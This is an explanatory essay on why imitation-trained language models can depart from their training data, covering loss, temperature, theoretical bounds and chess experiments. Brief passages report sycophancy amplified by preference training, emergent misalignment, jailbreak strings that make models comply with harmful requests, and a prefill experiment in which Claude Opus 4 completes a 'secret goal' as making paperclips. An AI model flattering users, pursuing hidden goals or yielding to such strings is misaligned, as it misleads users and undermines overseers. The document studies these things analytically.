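# When imitation-trained models behave unlike anything in their training data

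## What imitation training aims at, and what counts as a departure from the data

A language model is a computer program that takes the start of a passage and computes how likely each possible next word is. It produces answers, essays and computer code by choosing a word, adding it to the passage and repeating. The models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude acquire most of this ability by imitation. Their developers adjust them until they give high probability to what people, and increasingly other models, wrote next in a very large collection of text. Further training then turns the model into an assistant. Finished assistants sometimes behave in ways that seem to match nothing in that collection. How surprising this is depends on what imitation training aims at and what counts as a match.

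Imitation is a general method in machine learning. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines it as acquiring a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents, called the expert. The learner typically receives pairs of situations and the expert's actions in them. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next word. "Expert" fits badly here because nobody vetted the people who wrote the web's text for proficiency. "Demonstrator" is a more neutral name for a person or system whose output a model imitates.

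### The loss and where it is lowest

Models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At every position in a training text the model gives a probability to each token in its vocabulary, using only the tokens before that position. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next. A probability of 1 costs nothing, 0.5 costs 0.69 (with natural logarithms) and 0.01 costs 4.6. The average penalty over a text of N tokens is the cross-entropy loss:

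Loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability the model assigned to it, given all the earlier tokens. Training changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, in small steps that lower this average.

Take a toy vocabulary of three words: tea, coffee and water. Suppose that people in the training data, asked what they drink, answer tea 60 percent of the time, coffee 30 percent and water 10 percent. Different models would then incur these losses:

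| Model's probabilities for tea, coffee, water | Loss |
|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 (the data's own frequencies) | 0.898 |
| 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 1.003 |
| one third each | 1.099 |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.262 |
| 1, 0, 0 | infinite |

No other set of probabilities gives a lower loss than the top row. Write q for a word's frequency in the data and p for the model's probability. Moving a tiny amount of probability from coffee to tea changes the loss in proportion to q/p for coffee minus q/p for tea. If the two ratios differ, a move one way or the other lowers the loss, so at the minimum all three words have the same ratio. The q's and the p's each add up to 1, so that ratio must be 1. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) states that, in general, the loss equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between data and model, a measure of mismatch that is zero when the two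 distributions agree and positive otherwise. In the toy case the constant is 0.898, which comes from the variety among the drinkers and is the lowest loss any model can reach.

Imitation training aims to make a model match the proportions of answers in the data rather than pick the best or most common one. A model that always answered tea would guess the next drinker's reply correctly 60 percent of the time, against 46 percent for a model that guessed in proportion to the data. But the always-tea model's loss would be infinite, because it would give the other replies zero probability.

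In real text, almost any passage longer than a few sentences occurs only once, so the model has no tally of continuations to match and has to carry over patterns from other passages. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a text that opens with "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. Continuing it well requires a procedure for multiplying, so training a model only to predict token probabilities can still teach it arithmetic.

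### From base model to assistant

Developers call the first and largest stage of training pretraining. It produces a base model, which continues documents. Given a question, a base model may write an answer or five more questions, because some documents, such as exam papers, are lists of questions. Marks and colleagues recount that researchers could already get a base model to act as a rough assistant by formatting the input as a dialogue, in one case preceded by fourteen sample conversations. Post-training, which covers every later stage, makes the model respond as an assistant by default.

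Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, document the whole sequence for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, and published the data along with the intermediate models. The version that reasons at length before answering went through these stages:

| Stage | Material | What the training optimises | Imitation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific PDFs, code and other text | Cross-entropy | Yes |
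| Midtraining and long-context extension | 100 billion tokens chosen for quality, then 50 or 100 billion more to accustom the model to long documents | Cross-entropy | Yes |
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 2.3 million prompts with full responses | Cross-entropy on the responses | Yes |
| Preference training | 200,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse response | The gap in probability between the two, relative to the starting model | No |
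| Reinforcement learning | About 105,000 prompts, with a program or a judge model to score the answers | Expected reward | No |

Supervised fine-tuning changes the training examples but not the objective. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for telling whether a text was in a model's training set, describes fine-tuning as next-token prediction on prompt-response pairs. However, people no longer write most of the example responses. Two other language models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of those for Olmo 3, and its midtraining mix already contained about 8 percent machine-written reasoning and 6 percent instruction examples. A habit not found in human writing may therefore be copied accurately from the training data.

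Preference training uses comparisons between answers. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the second model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. For Olmo 3, a model with 32 billion parameters supplied the preferred answers and a model from the same family with 0.6 billion supplied the rejected ones, so no person compared the answers.

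Reinforcement learning can work without example answers. The model produces its own answers, a checker scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook, Verma (2026) writes that fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste as a learned judge measures it, and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards teaches judgment against a program. In the toy vocabulary, suppose coffee earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. Unlike an imitator, the best possible model then answers coffee every time, however many people wrote tea in the data. Xie and colleagues note that, in general, training shifts probability toward whatever earns more reward, regardless of its frequency in the data. Some recipes add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, but Ettinger and colleagues left it out.

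The order of stages varies, so two assistants described as "post-trained" may have quite different training histories. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes another open model that followed the same sequence as Olmo 3. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares base models with their post-trained versions. One of its models, Apertus 1.5, went through reinforcement learning before DPO, and another, an Olmo variant, went straight from base model to reinforcement learning.

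A model's output also depends on the temperature, a setting that still matters after training ends. Software generates text by drawing each token at random from the model's probabilities, and the temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives the rule, which is to raise each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescale the results to add up to 1. At temperature 1 the toy model keeps its 60, 30 and 10 percent. At 0.5 the figures become 78, 20 and 2, and near 0 the answer is always tea. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 therefore reduces water from one answer in ten to about one in fifty without any change to the model. Ettinger and colleagues score their models at 0.6 and also exclude the least likely tokens. Excluding them is useful because occasional draws from the far tail can make text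 degenerate even at temperature 1, as *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) notes. Outsiders cannot always choose the temperature. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, for example, no longer accepts sampling parameters, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

### Four ways to be unlike the data

The claim that a model behaves unlike its training data can have four meanings, and evidence for one may give no support to another.

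The claim may be that the model is more skilled, or less skilled, than any single demonstrator. A chess model, for example, might beat every player whose games it copied. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis caution that imitation is not generally designed to surpass the expert, and the exceptions they list add some further mechanism. As an example of worse performance, language models with advanced mathematical abilities have answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Marks and colleagues consider this error not very human-like and attribute it to the limits of the underlying model. Testing a claim about skill requires scoring the model and each demonstrator on the same task. To show that the model is more skilled, its score must exceed the best demonstrator's, because a faithful copy of a mixed group can outscore its weaker members but never, on average, its best. This comparison is feasible for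 chess, where databases name the players, but seldom for web text.

A model can also match some individuals perfectly and still get the overall frequencies wrong. If the toy model answered coffee 95 percent of the time, it would resemble the many people who always drink coffee but depart plainly from the data as a whole. Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, raises the same issue, since people flatter too. To identify a departure, one has to compare the rate of the behaviour in the model's output at temperature 1 with its rate in the data in similar contexts. "The data" here has to mean the mix the model was trained on, not the web. Ettinger and colleagues drew about 6 trillion tokens from a pool of 9 trillion and greatly increased the share of science and software. In one illustration of their method, they discard the lowest-quality 40 percent of pages on a topic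 and repeat the top 5 percent seven times.

Some inputs never appear in the training data, so the model has no frequency to match. Marks and colleagues discuss strings, found by automated search, that make models comply with harmful requests. These strings are jumbles of punctuation and broken phrases that no person would write. A more ordinary case is a model writing at length. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) points out that in training the model always continues genuine text by a single token, whereas in use it continues its own output, so errors accumulate and lead to contexts the data never covered. Another case is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad example becomes harmful on unrelated questions. However, a new input alone does little to show that the model's behavior departs from the data. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis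 count sensible responses to unseen but structurally similar situations among the benefits of imitation. It is more useful to compare the behavior with a rule for extending the data, stated before anyone looks at the result, or with the behavior of other models that fit the same data equally well.

Finally, the behaviour may come from a later training stage with a different objective. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored 37.0 after supervised fine-tuning, 34.4 after preference training, 47.6 after reinforcement learning and 68.1 after a longer run of it. Some of that rise came from training for the test, because the reinforcement-learning prompts used constraints from the benchmark's own training portion. Preference training gives cleaner evidence that the objective matters. Ettinger and colleagues found that training their fine-tuned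 model further to imitate answers from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 made it worse, and concluded that learning from imitation was near saturation. The model improved when they trained it on the contrast between such answers and much poorer ones.

Testing whether a training stage changed a model's behavior requires comparing the same model before and after that stage, with the same prompts and sampling. The layout of the conversation can also affect the comparison. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer from a user.

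### Why absence is hard to show

Outsiders usually cannot just search a model's training data for similar behaviour, because most developers do not publish the data. Where the data are open, *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents the first system that traces a model's output back to a full corpus of trillions of tokens within seconds, but it finds only word-for-word matches. Even for exact wording, what counts as present in the data is hard to define. A text usually counts as part of the training set if it shares a long enough run of tokens with it, but *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) shows that models can complete texts word for word even when this definition counts them as absent.

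Paraphrase is the larger problem. Ettinger and colleagues removed test questions from their post-training data by looking for shared runs of eight tokens, which misses reworded questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the entire Olmo 3 post-training set by meaning to find reworded equivalents of benchmark questions. They then fine-tuned models on such duplicates. Scores on other questions from the same benchmark rose about as much as they would have with exact copies, or more, while training on items that were only similar in topic gave no such gain. Text that a string search would miss can therefore measurably affect scores. The search covered only a few million examples, a tiny fraction of the amount used in pretraining.

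A behaviour can also resemble the training data more loosely than a paraphrase does, and no search exists for that kind of resemblance. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a half-sentence about not revealing a secret goal, and the model completed it with making paperclips. They find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal, but stories about AI takeover often mention it. Whether the completion is unlike the data depends on whether one looks for the same sentence or for the stock character of an AI that wants to make paperclips, and Marks and colleagues concede that such cases are often hard to judge. Experiments with small, fully known training sets and comparisons between training stages are more reliable than any claim that a behaviour has no precedent on the web.

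### What one could have predicted

A more practical test is to derive a prediction from the objective and check it. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) did this for models' confidence in their answers in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled many answers to each question at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Suppose a base model is 70 percent confident on questions where it is right 60 percent of the time. Shifting some probability away from its favoured answers would lower the cross-entropy loss, and pretraining should already have made such an easy improvement. Base models should therefore be calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches their accuracy, provided they can predict which answer they will give before they start writing it. Of the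 argument's three steps, one has a rigorous proof and the other two have been proved only in weaker versions.

The results nonetheless fit this account. Across models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and four sets of questions, base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Instruction-tuned models were not reliably calibrated, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step, where the answer is hard to foresee at the outset. Xie and colleagues also ran an experiment that varied only the training method, starting from a version of Qwen3 that had already been through reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.163 to 0.034, while DPO and reinforcement learning on the same data made confidence less reliable.

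Calibration is easier to predict from the objective than flattery or malice, because the loss directly scores the model's probabilities. The loss has no term for flattery or malice, so predictions about them depend on the data and on whatever rule the model uses to extend the data to new situations. For each such behaviour, the question is what one could have predicted from the objective and the data alone.

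## What theory says the objective does and does not settle

As well as deriving calibration from the imitation objective, researchers have proved results about how skilled an imitator can be, how its mistakes build up over a long output and how often it must state falsehoods. The proofs concern idealised learners, and several conclusions reverse when one assumption changes.

### A perfect copy of a mixed group

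Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, asked when a model trained on the answers of several people of different ability, the demonstrators, can score higher than the best of them. They assume that the model has unlimited data and can represent any function from inputs to probabilities. The demonstrators all face the same range of inputs, every possible input has some chance of appearing in training, and a demonstrator picked uniformly at random answers each one. A reward function that plays no part in training scores the answers.

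As in the tea-and-coffee example, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the data's. Here those are the plain average of the demonstrators' probabilities:

f̂(y | x) = (1/k) × Σ fᵢ(y | x)

In this formula, k is the number of demonstrators and fᵢ(y | x) is the probability that demonstrator i gives answer y to input x. Expected reward is a weighted sum of answer probabilities, so the model's expected reward is the average of the demonstrators' expected rewards. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so at temperature 1 a perfect imitator never beats its best demonstrator (Proposition 1). For example, if three chess players find the best move in 30, 50 and 70 percent of positions, the model finds it in 50 percent.

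The proof also applies if the reward measures flattery instead of skill. If three writers contribute equally to the training data and flatter in 10, 20 and 60 percent of their replies, a model that imitates them ideally flatters in 30 percent. If a model flatters more than its most flattering demonstrator on familiar inputs at temperature 1, something other than ideal imitation of an even mixture must explain the excess.

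Real data are seldom an even mixture, because people tend to write about what they know. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption, and the ceiling no longer applies. Suppose a lawyer gets 90 percent of legal questions right and 30 percent of cryptography questions, and a cryptographer has the opposite scores. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 60 percent. If each wrote half the training answers in both subjects, a model that matches the data exactly and is sampled at temperature 1 also scores 60 percent. But if each wrote 90 percent of the answers in their own field and 10 percent in the other, the model is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84 percent of the time in both subjects, so it outscores both people on the test.

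For two demonstrators a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that beating both requires

E[(rₐ − r_b) × (gₐ − g_b)] > 0

Here r is a demonstrator's expected reward on a question, g is the probability that this demonstrator wrote the answer to it, and E is the average over test questions. The condition is that whoever is better at a question also tends to be more likely to have answered it. This is necessary for the model to outscore its best demonstrator, but not sufficient. A lawyer who is better than a colleague at everything and also writes more of everything satisfies the condition, yet mixing in the colleague's answers can only lower the model's score below the lawyer's. The rule that a faithful copy of a group never outscores its best member is therefore safe only for evenly mixed groups, so it can't be relied on for the web, which is not evenly mixed.

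### Low temperature as a vote

Lowering the temperature can also take a model past the ceiling, even with uniform mixing. Zhang and colleagues' Proposition 2 states that a model gets more reward than the best demonstrator at every temperature below some threshold if and only if it would do so by always giving its most probable answer. As the temperature falls, probability concentrates on the top answer, so the expected reward approaches the reward for that answer.

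Proposition 3 applies this to a single demonstrator who plays the best move except when picking at random. Suppose there are five legal moves and the demonstrator picks among them at random three-quarters of the time. The best move then has probability 0.25 + 0.75/5 = 0.40, and each of the others has 0.15. Raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling gives the middle column below.

| Temperature | Best move, standard rule | Best move, formula in *Transcendence* |
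|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 29% |
| 0.25 | 93% | 40% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 97% |

The right-hand column differs because Zhang and colleagues define temperature by applying the softmax function, which exponentiates and rescales, to the probabilities themselves. Text-generation software applies it to their logarithms, which is equivalent to the power rule. Under the printed formula, a temperature of 1 does not return the original distribution. The propositions still hold because both rules put all the probability on the top answer as the temperature approaches zero, but the formula is not a reliable guide to practical temperatures.

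In Proposition 4, several demonstrators each know one part of the subject perfectly and guess on the rest. With five demonstrators, five equal parts and five possible answers, each demonstrator scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 36 percent. The model also scores 36 percent at temperature 1. But on every question it gives the right answer a probability of 36 percent and each wrong answer 16 percent, so it scores 100 percent near temperature 0.

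Zhang and colleagues describe this as a majority vote. The analogy is slightly loose, because the model averages the demonstrators' probabilities rather than counting their first choices. If two players each make the right move 45 percent of the time, and each makes a different blunder the other 55 percent, the right move is neither player's most common choice. But in the average, the right move has 45 percent and each blunder has 27.5 percent, so a low temperature selects the right move.

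Voting removes errors only when people err in different ways. Suppose 60 percent of answers in the training data repeat the same misconception and the rest are correct. A model that has learned these proportions perfectly gives the right answer 40 percent of the time at temperature 1, and almost never near temperature 0. Likewise, if 60 percent of replies in some context flatter the other person, the model almost always flatters near temperature 0. Low temperature can therefore turn a common human habit into a nearly constant one in the model, with no change in the training objective.

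Denoising selects the top answer from those the demonstrators would give, so it cannot supply one that none of them would. Zhang and colleagues write that it "does not offer any evidence" of solutions beyond a human expert's reach. A long series of familiar moves may still produce a game nobody has played.

### Slips that lead to more slips

These propositions are about scoring single answers to a fixed set of questions. They leave out the errors that accumulate when a model continues its own output, as it does in a game, a conversation or a long document.

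In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell bounded how much worse an imitator can do than its demonstrator. Let ε be the probability that the imitator acts differently from the demonstrator in the situations the demonstrator reaches, and let a task have T steps, each with a loss of at most 1. The imitator's total loss can then exceed the demonstrator's by up to T²ε. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short informal derivation. The imitator makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. In the worst case, the mistake puts it in a situation that no demonstration covers, and all T − t + 1 steps from step t onward go wrong. Summing the expected loss over t gives a total of order T²ε, or T if that is smaller.

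With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10 lost steps and the sum is 4.9. If each slip spoiled only its own step, the expected loss would be 0.1. With T = 1,000, the sum is 368 lost steps, compared with 1 if each slip spoiled only its own step.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that the quadratic bound is tight, since the loss does grow that fast in some problems. They also offer a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The imitator acts, the demonstrator labels the right action in every situation the imitator reached, and the imitator retrains on all the data collected so far. If the imitator's error rate in the situations it reaches is ε, its extra loss is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards.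 For a driver who can steer back from the verge, u is small, and u = 1 gives the 0.1 in the example. Where a single mistake is irreparable, u can be as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic again.

Pretraining is imitation without correction, because nobody shows the model how a person would continue one of its own bad paragraphs.

Compounding error seemed a basic flaw of next-token prediction until Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, redid the analysis for the loss that language models use. The older analysis counts wrong actions. The logarithmic loss instead adds up over a document to the loss on the whole document, so minimising it fits the distribution of whole sequences. Foster and colleagues therefore compare entire sequences. An imitator and a demonstrator who start together stay in the same situations until they first disagree, so the chance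 that they disagree anywhere is the same whichever of them chooses the actions. However badly the imitator then does in unfamiliar situations, it can lose no more than the total reward available.

For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation, their bound is

Shortfall ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the range of the total reward, |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among, n is the number of demonstrations and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The length of the task does not appear. A million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.01 give a shortfall of at most 1.5 percent of R, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000. When every step earns its own reward, R grows with the length, and the shortfall grows in proportion to length instead of its square. None of this contradicts Ross and Bagnell, whose bound takes the per-step error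 rate as given. Foster and colleagues show that the logarithmic loss controls something stronger, the chance of a slip anywhere in the sequence.

Language models comfortably meet only one of the result's three conditions, which is that the same parameters are used at every step. Another condition is that the demonstrator is deterministic, and writers are not. If the demonstrator varies and there is a reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the output's length. If there is one reward for the whole output, the number needed still doesn't depend on length, but the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of demonstrations.

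The remaining condition is that one of the candidate policies matches the demonstrator exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study what happens when none does. They measure the mismatch between model and data over whole sequences by the squared Hellinger distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Even if the best available model has a mismatch of 0.0001, next-token training can produce one with a mismatch on the order of 0.0001 times the sequence length, or about 0.1 at 1,000 tokens. In the worst case, the mismatch grows this way under every objective that sums a loss over tokens. A different estimator avoids this growth but is impractical to compute.

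Whether errors must compound in a language model therefore depends on how closely a finite network can represent the distribution of human text, which nobody can measure directly. I expect some compounding, because an exact match is so implausible.

 Even then, the bounds limit only how far the output deteriorates. They do not predict what form the deterioration takes.

### Why a calibrated model states falsehoods

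The objective gives reason to expect falsehoods from a model even when its training data contains none. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) imagine a training set with no errors. Each document contains at most one fact, a fixed source produces the documents independently, and the model writes without a prompt. The facts are arbitrary, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday, so no rule lets anyone infer the ones missing from the training set.

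The argument starts from an old estimate by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If 20 percent of the observations in a large sample are of things that occur exactly once, the next observation has roughly a 20 percent chance of being something new. A calibrated model must therefore give about 20 percent of its probability to statements absent from its training data. Nothing in the data separates the true statements among these from the false ones, and there are far more false ones, so nearly all of the 20 percent goes to falsehoods.

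Under a regularity assumption, the simplest form of the bound holds with probability of at least 99 percent:

Falsehood rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Suppose that a model is trained on a million facts and no falsehoods, and that 20 percent of the facts appear only once. If its miscalibration is 0.01 and there are a million possible falsehoods for every fact, the bound is 0.20 − 0.01 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 18 percent.

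A model that repeats only sentences from its training set gives zero probability to new facts that make up 20 percent of what the source produces, so its miscalibration is 0.20 and the bound disappears. The argument also does not cover two kinds of fact. Facts that appear many times, such as the titles of published articles, are mostly in the training data already, and systematic facts, such as sums, follow rules that a model can learn. Invented references, a well-known failing of chatbots, therefore need another explanation, such as limited capacity.

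*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to prompts and to models that can answer "I don't know". It compares writing with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid, on a test set that is half valid statements and half random errors. Any language model can serve as a judge by accepting statements to which it gives more than a certain probability. The model's error rate when writing is then at least twice its error rate as a judge, minus the ratio of valid statements to possible errors and minus a calibration gap δ. If the judge is wrong 10 percent of the time, there are 100 possible errors for each valid statement and δ is 0.01, at least 18 percent of what the model writes is wrong.

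They argue that pretraining should keep δ small for the same reason that it should calibrate a base model's confidence. If δ were large, the model could lower its loss just by rescaling the probabilities of the statements that the judge accepts, because the slope of the loss under that rescaling has magnitude δ.

For birthdays, Kalai and colleagues give the rule of thumb that if 20 percent of the facts appear once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20 percent wrong. Their theorem subtracts several corrections from that figure, including one that shrinks slowly and equals (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. With the same 20 percent share, 364 wrong dates per person and perfect calibration, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least about 8 percent for a million examples and 18 percent for a hundred million. The rule of thumb is therefore close to the theorem's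 bound only for very large samples. The bound could not be made much higher, because Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate barely exceeds the share of facts seen once.

These results don't make falsehoods inevitable in a finished assistant. A system that answered only from a question-answer database and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never err, though it would be a poor model of text. Kalai and colleagues partly blame grading for the falsehoods that persist through later training. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess with a 30 percent chance of being right scores 0.3 points more on average than "I don't know".

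Giving up calibration is not enough to prevent falsehoods. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define innovation as the probability that a model assigns to statements outside its training data. In Kalai and Vempala's setting, the training data are all true, so a model that states falsehoods must innovate. Das and Srivastava prove that, with high probability, a model that innovates also states falsehoods, whether or not it is calibrated. They also prove that more training data alone does not remove these falsehoods if the model still innovates.

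The proof assumes that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for arbitrary facts, such as someone's birthday or what they had for lunch, but it rules out the kind of generalisation that lets a model multiply two numbers it has never seen together. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to novelty in general. The bound's exact figures also call for caution. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports that attempts to fit precise coefficients gave results that varied significantly with the type of model, its capacity and the data, so the paper relies on the qualitative relationship instead.

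### Where the data stop

Zhang and colleagues assumed that every input has some chance of appearing in training. Without that assumption, the loss does not determine a single best model, because it is an average over the training distribution. An input with zero probability adds nothing to that average, whatever the model does with it.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, demonstrate this with strings of a's followed by equally many b's, such as aabb. These strings follow two rules. The counts match, and no a comes after a b. A prompt such as abaa breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in the data, but a model can still complete it so that the counts match. They trained an ordinary transformer and found that it did this on 43.7 percent of such prompts, averaged over 20 runs. They then trained two more models, adding a loss term that used helpful examples for one and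 poisoned examples for the other. All three models reached the same minimal test loss but differed widely in how often they made the counts match.

Almost any prompt has some tiny probability in real text, so in principle the objective still has a unique optimum. In practice, this changes little. Suppose that one document in a million contains a certain kind of question, and people respond cautiously to it 90 percent of the time. A model that responds cautiously only 10 percent of the time has an extra loss of 1.76 on those documents, which is less than two millionths when averaged over all documents. Reizinger and colleagues prove a version of this for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They take a distribution that has this ability and construct another that lacks it but is arbitrarily close by the measure that training minimises.

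What a model does on such inputs depends on the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to arrive at some solutions over others that fit equally well. Abreu and colleagues give the example of two-step questions, such as who governs the place where someone died. One solution stores the answer to every training question in a table. Another stores single facts and looks up two in turn. Both have zero loss on the training questions, but only the second can answer a new question whose two facts come from different demonstrators. If the learner always arrives at the solution that needs fewer table entries, it will arrive at the second when 10,000 training questions are built from 2,000 single facts, unless chaining two lookups takes the equivalent of more than 8,000 extra entries. With 1,000 questions, this result is no longer guaranteed. The same objective can therefore lead to memorising or to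 combining knowledge, depending on the amount of data and on an assumption about the learner.

*Facts in Stats* (2025) found in its experiments that variety in the training data also matters. Models trained on too narrow a range of contexts reached perfect accuracy on familiar material but failed on unfamiliar material, while training on more diverse contexts led to solutions that worked on both. The paper leaves open whether diversity eliminates the bad solutions or only makes the good ones easier to find.

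The bias can differ between training runs. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) compares 100 runs of one language model at judging whether one sentence follows from another. The runs performed similarly on ordinary test questions, but their accuracy ranged from 4 to 76 percent on one category of unfamiliar sentences designed to defeat shallow shortcuts. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports the same pattern in medical imaging, genomics and other fields, where models that perform similarly on held-out data can behave very differently in use.

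A behaviour that the objective does not determine may still be predictable. A bias that recurs across runs supports forecasts, and the transformer scored 43.7 percent, up from zero before training. But such forecasts depend on knowledge of the learner, which has to come from experiments.

### What idealised learners leave open

A theorem showing that an outcome is possible does not explain why it occurred in a particular case. If a chess model outplays everyone in its training data, the cause could be that it was sampled at a low temperature, that strong players supplied most of the moves in the positions they understood, or that the model learned a rule that carries over to new positions. Only varying the temperature and the mix of demonstrators can distinguish these explanations. The theorem's assumptions also fail in chess, because most positions beyond the opening occur just once in the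 records and no position has a move from every player.

Worst-case examples are similarly limited. They refute the claim that a low loss guarantees good behaviour, but they don't show how often ordinary training goes wrong. Ross and Bagnell's quadratic growth in error arises in problems that theorists built to produce it, and Reizinger and colleagues constructed by hand a distribution that lacks in-context learning.

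The results also cover only imitation training. Preference training and reinforcement learning do not train a model to match the proportions in its data, so an assistant that has been through them can flatter more than any writer it learned from without contradicting Proposition 1. The proposition does not rule out emergent misalignment either. The fine-tuning in that case is still imitation, but the questions that reveal the harm lie outside the narrow set of training examples, and many solutions fit those examples equally well. Predicting which solution training will reach requires a measure of simplicity for real networks, and a count of table entries is only a stand-in for that measure.

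## Experiments on outperforming the demonstrators

Chess is a good test of whether an imitator can outperform the people it copies, because ratings put people and programs on one scale. Zhang and colleagues used it to check their propositions about low temperature. They started with about a billion games played on the website Lichess in 2023 and trained three models of 50 million parameters each: ChessFormer 1000, ChessFormer 1300 and ChessFormer 1500. Each model was trained only on games by players rated below the number in its name.

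The models learned from game records in standard notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6", and predicted them one character at a time. They were given no board, rules or player ratings, and their output was not restricted to legal moves. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

Each model then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish, 100 at each of three strength settings. Zhang and colleagues had rated these settings at 1552, 1842 and 2142 by playing them against other programs on Lichess. At a temperature of 0.001, where a model practically always takes its most probable character, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, though the paper later puts ChessFormer 1000 nearer 1450. Under the usual rating formula, a 1450-rated player scores about 93 percent against a 1000-rated opponent. The two models outperformed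 their demonstrators only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts, and ChessFormer 1500 did not outperform its demonstrators at any temperature.

These are modest levels of play. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) reports that the mean rating on Lichess is 1525 and that only 5 percent of players are rated below 1000. ChessFormer 1000 learned from some of the weakest players on the site and played at close to the average level.

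### Where the extra rating comes from

A weak player often plays sensibly for many moves and then loses the game with one blunder. A vote among players removes such blunders if different players make different ones. In one position from the paper, Black's rook is pinned against the queen, so every move except one loses a lot of material. As the temperature falls, ChessFormer converges on the move that avoids this loss.

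To see how the gain was spread over a game, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 had played at temperature 0.001 against the weakest Stockfish setting. For each of the model's roughly 38 moves per game, they sampled 100 alternatives at temperature 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each.

| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Engine's first choice played | Move among engine's top five |
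|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.80% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.79% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 39.95% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 gains an average of 2.15 percentage points a move. The gain is uneven, with relatively large improvements, some of more than 5 points, in a small share of positions. This is what one would expect if low temperature mainly removes blunders, since most reasonable moves in a quiet position are about equally good. The engine's first choice became only 7 points more common, which also suggests that the gain comes more from avoiding bad moves than from finding brilliant ones. The per-move gains cannot be added up to predict a game result, because Stockfish's estimates assume strong play afterwards and both sides keep making mistakes.

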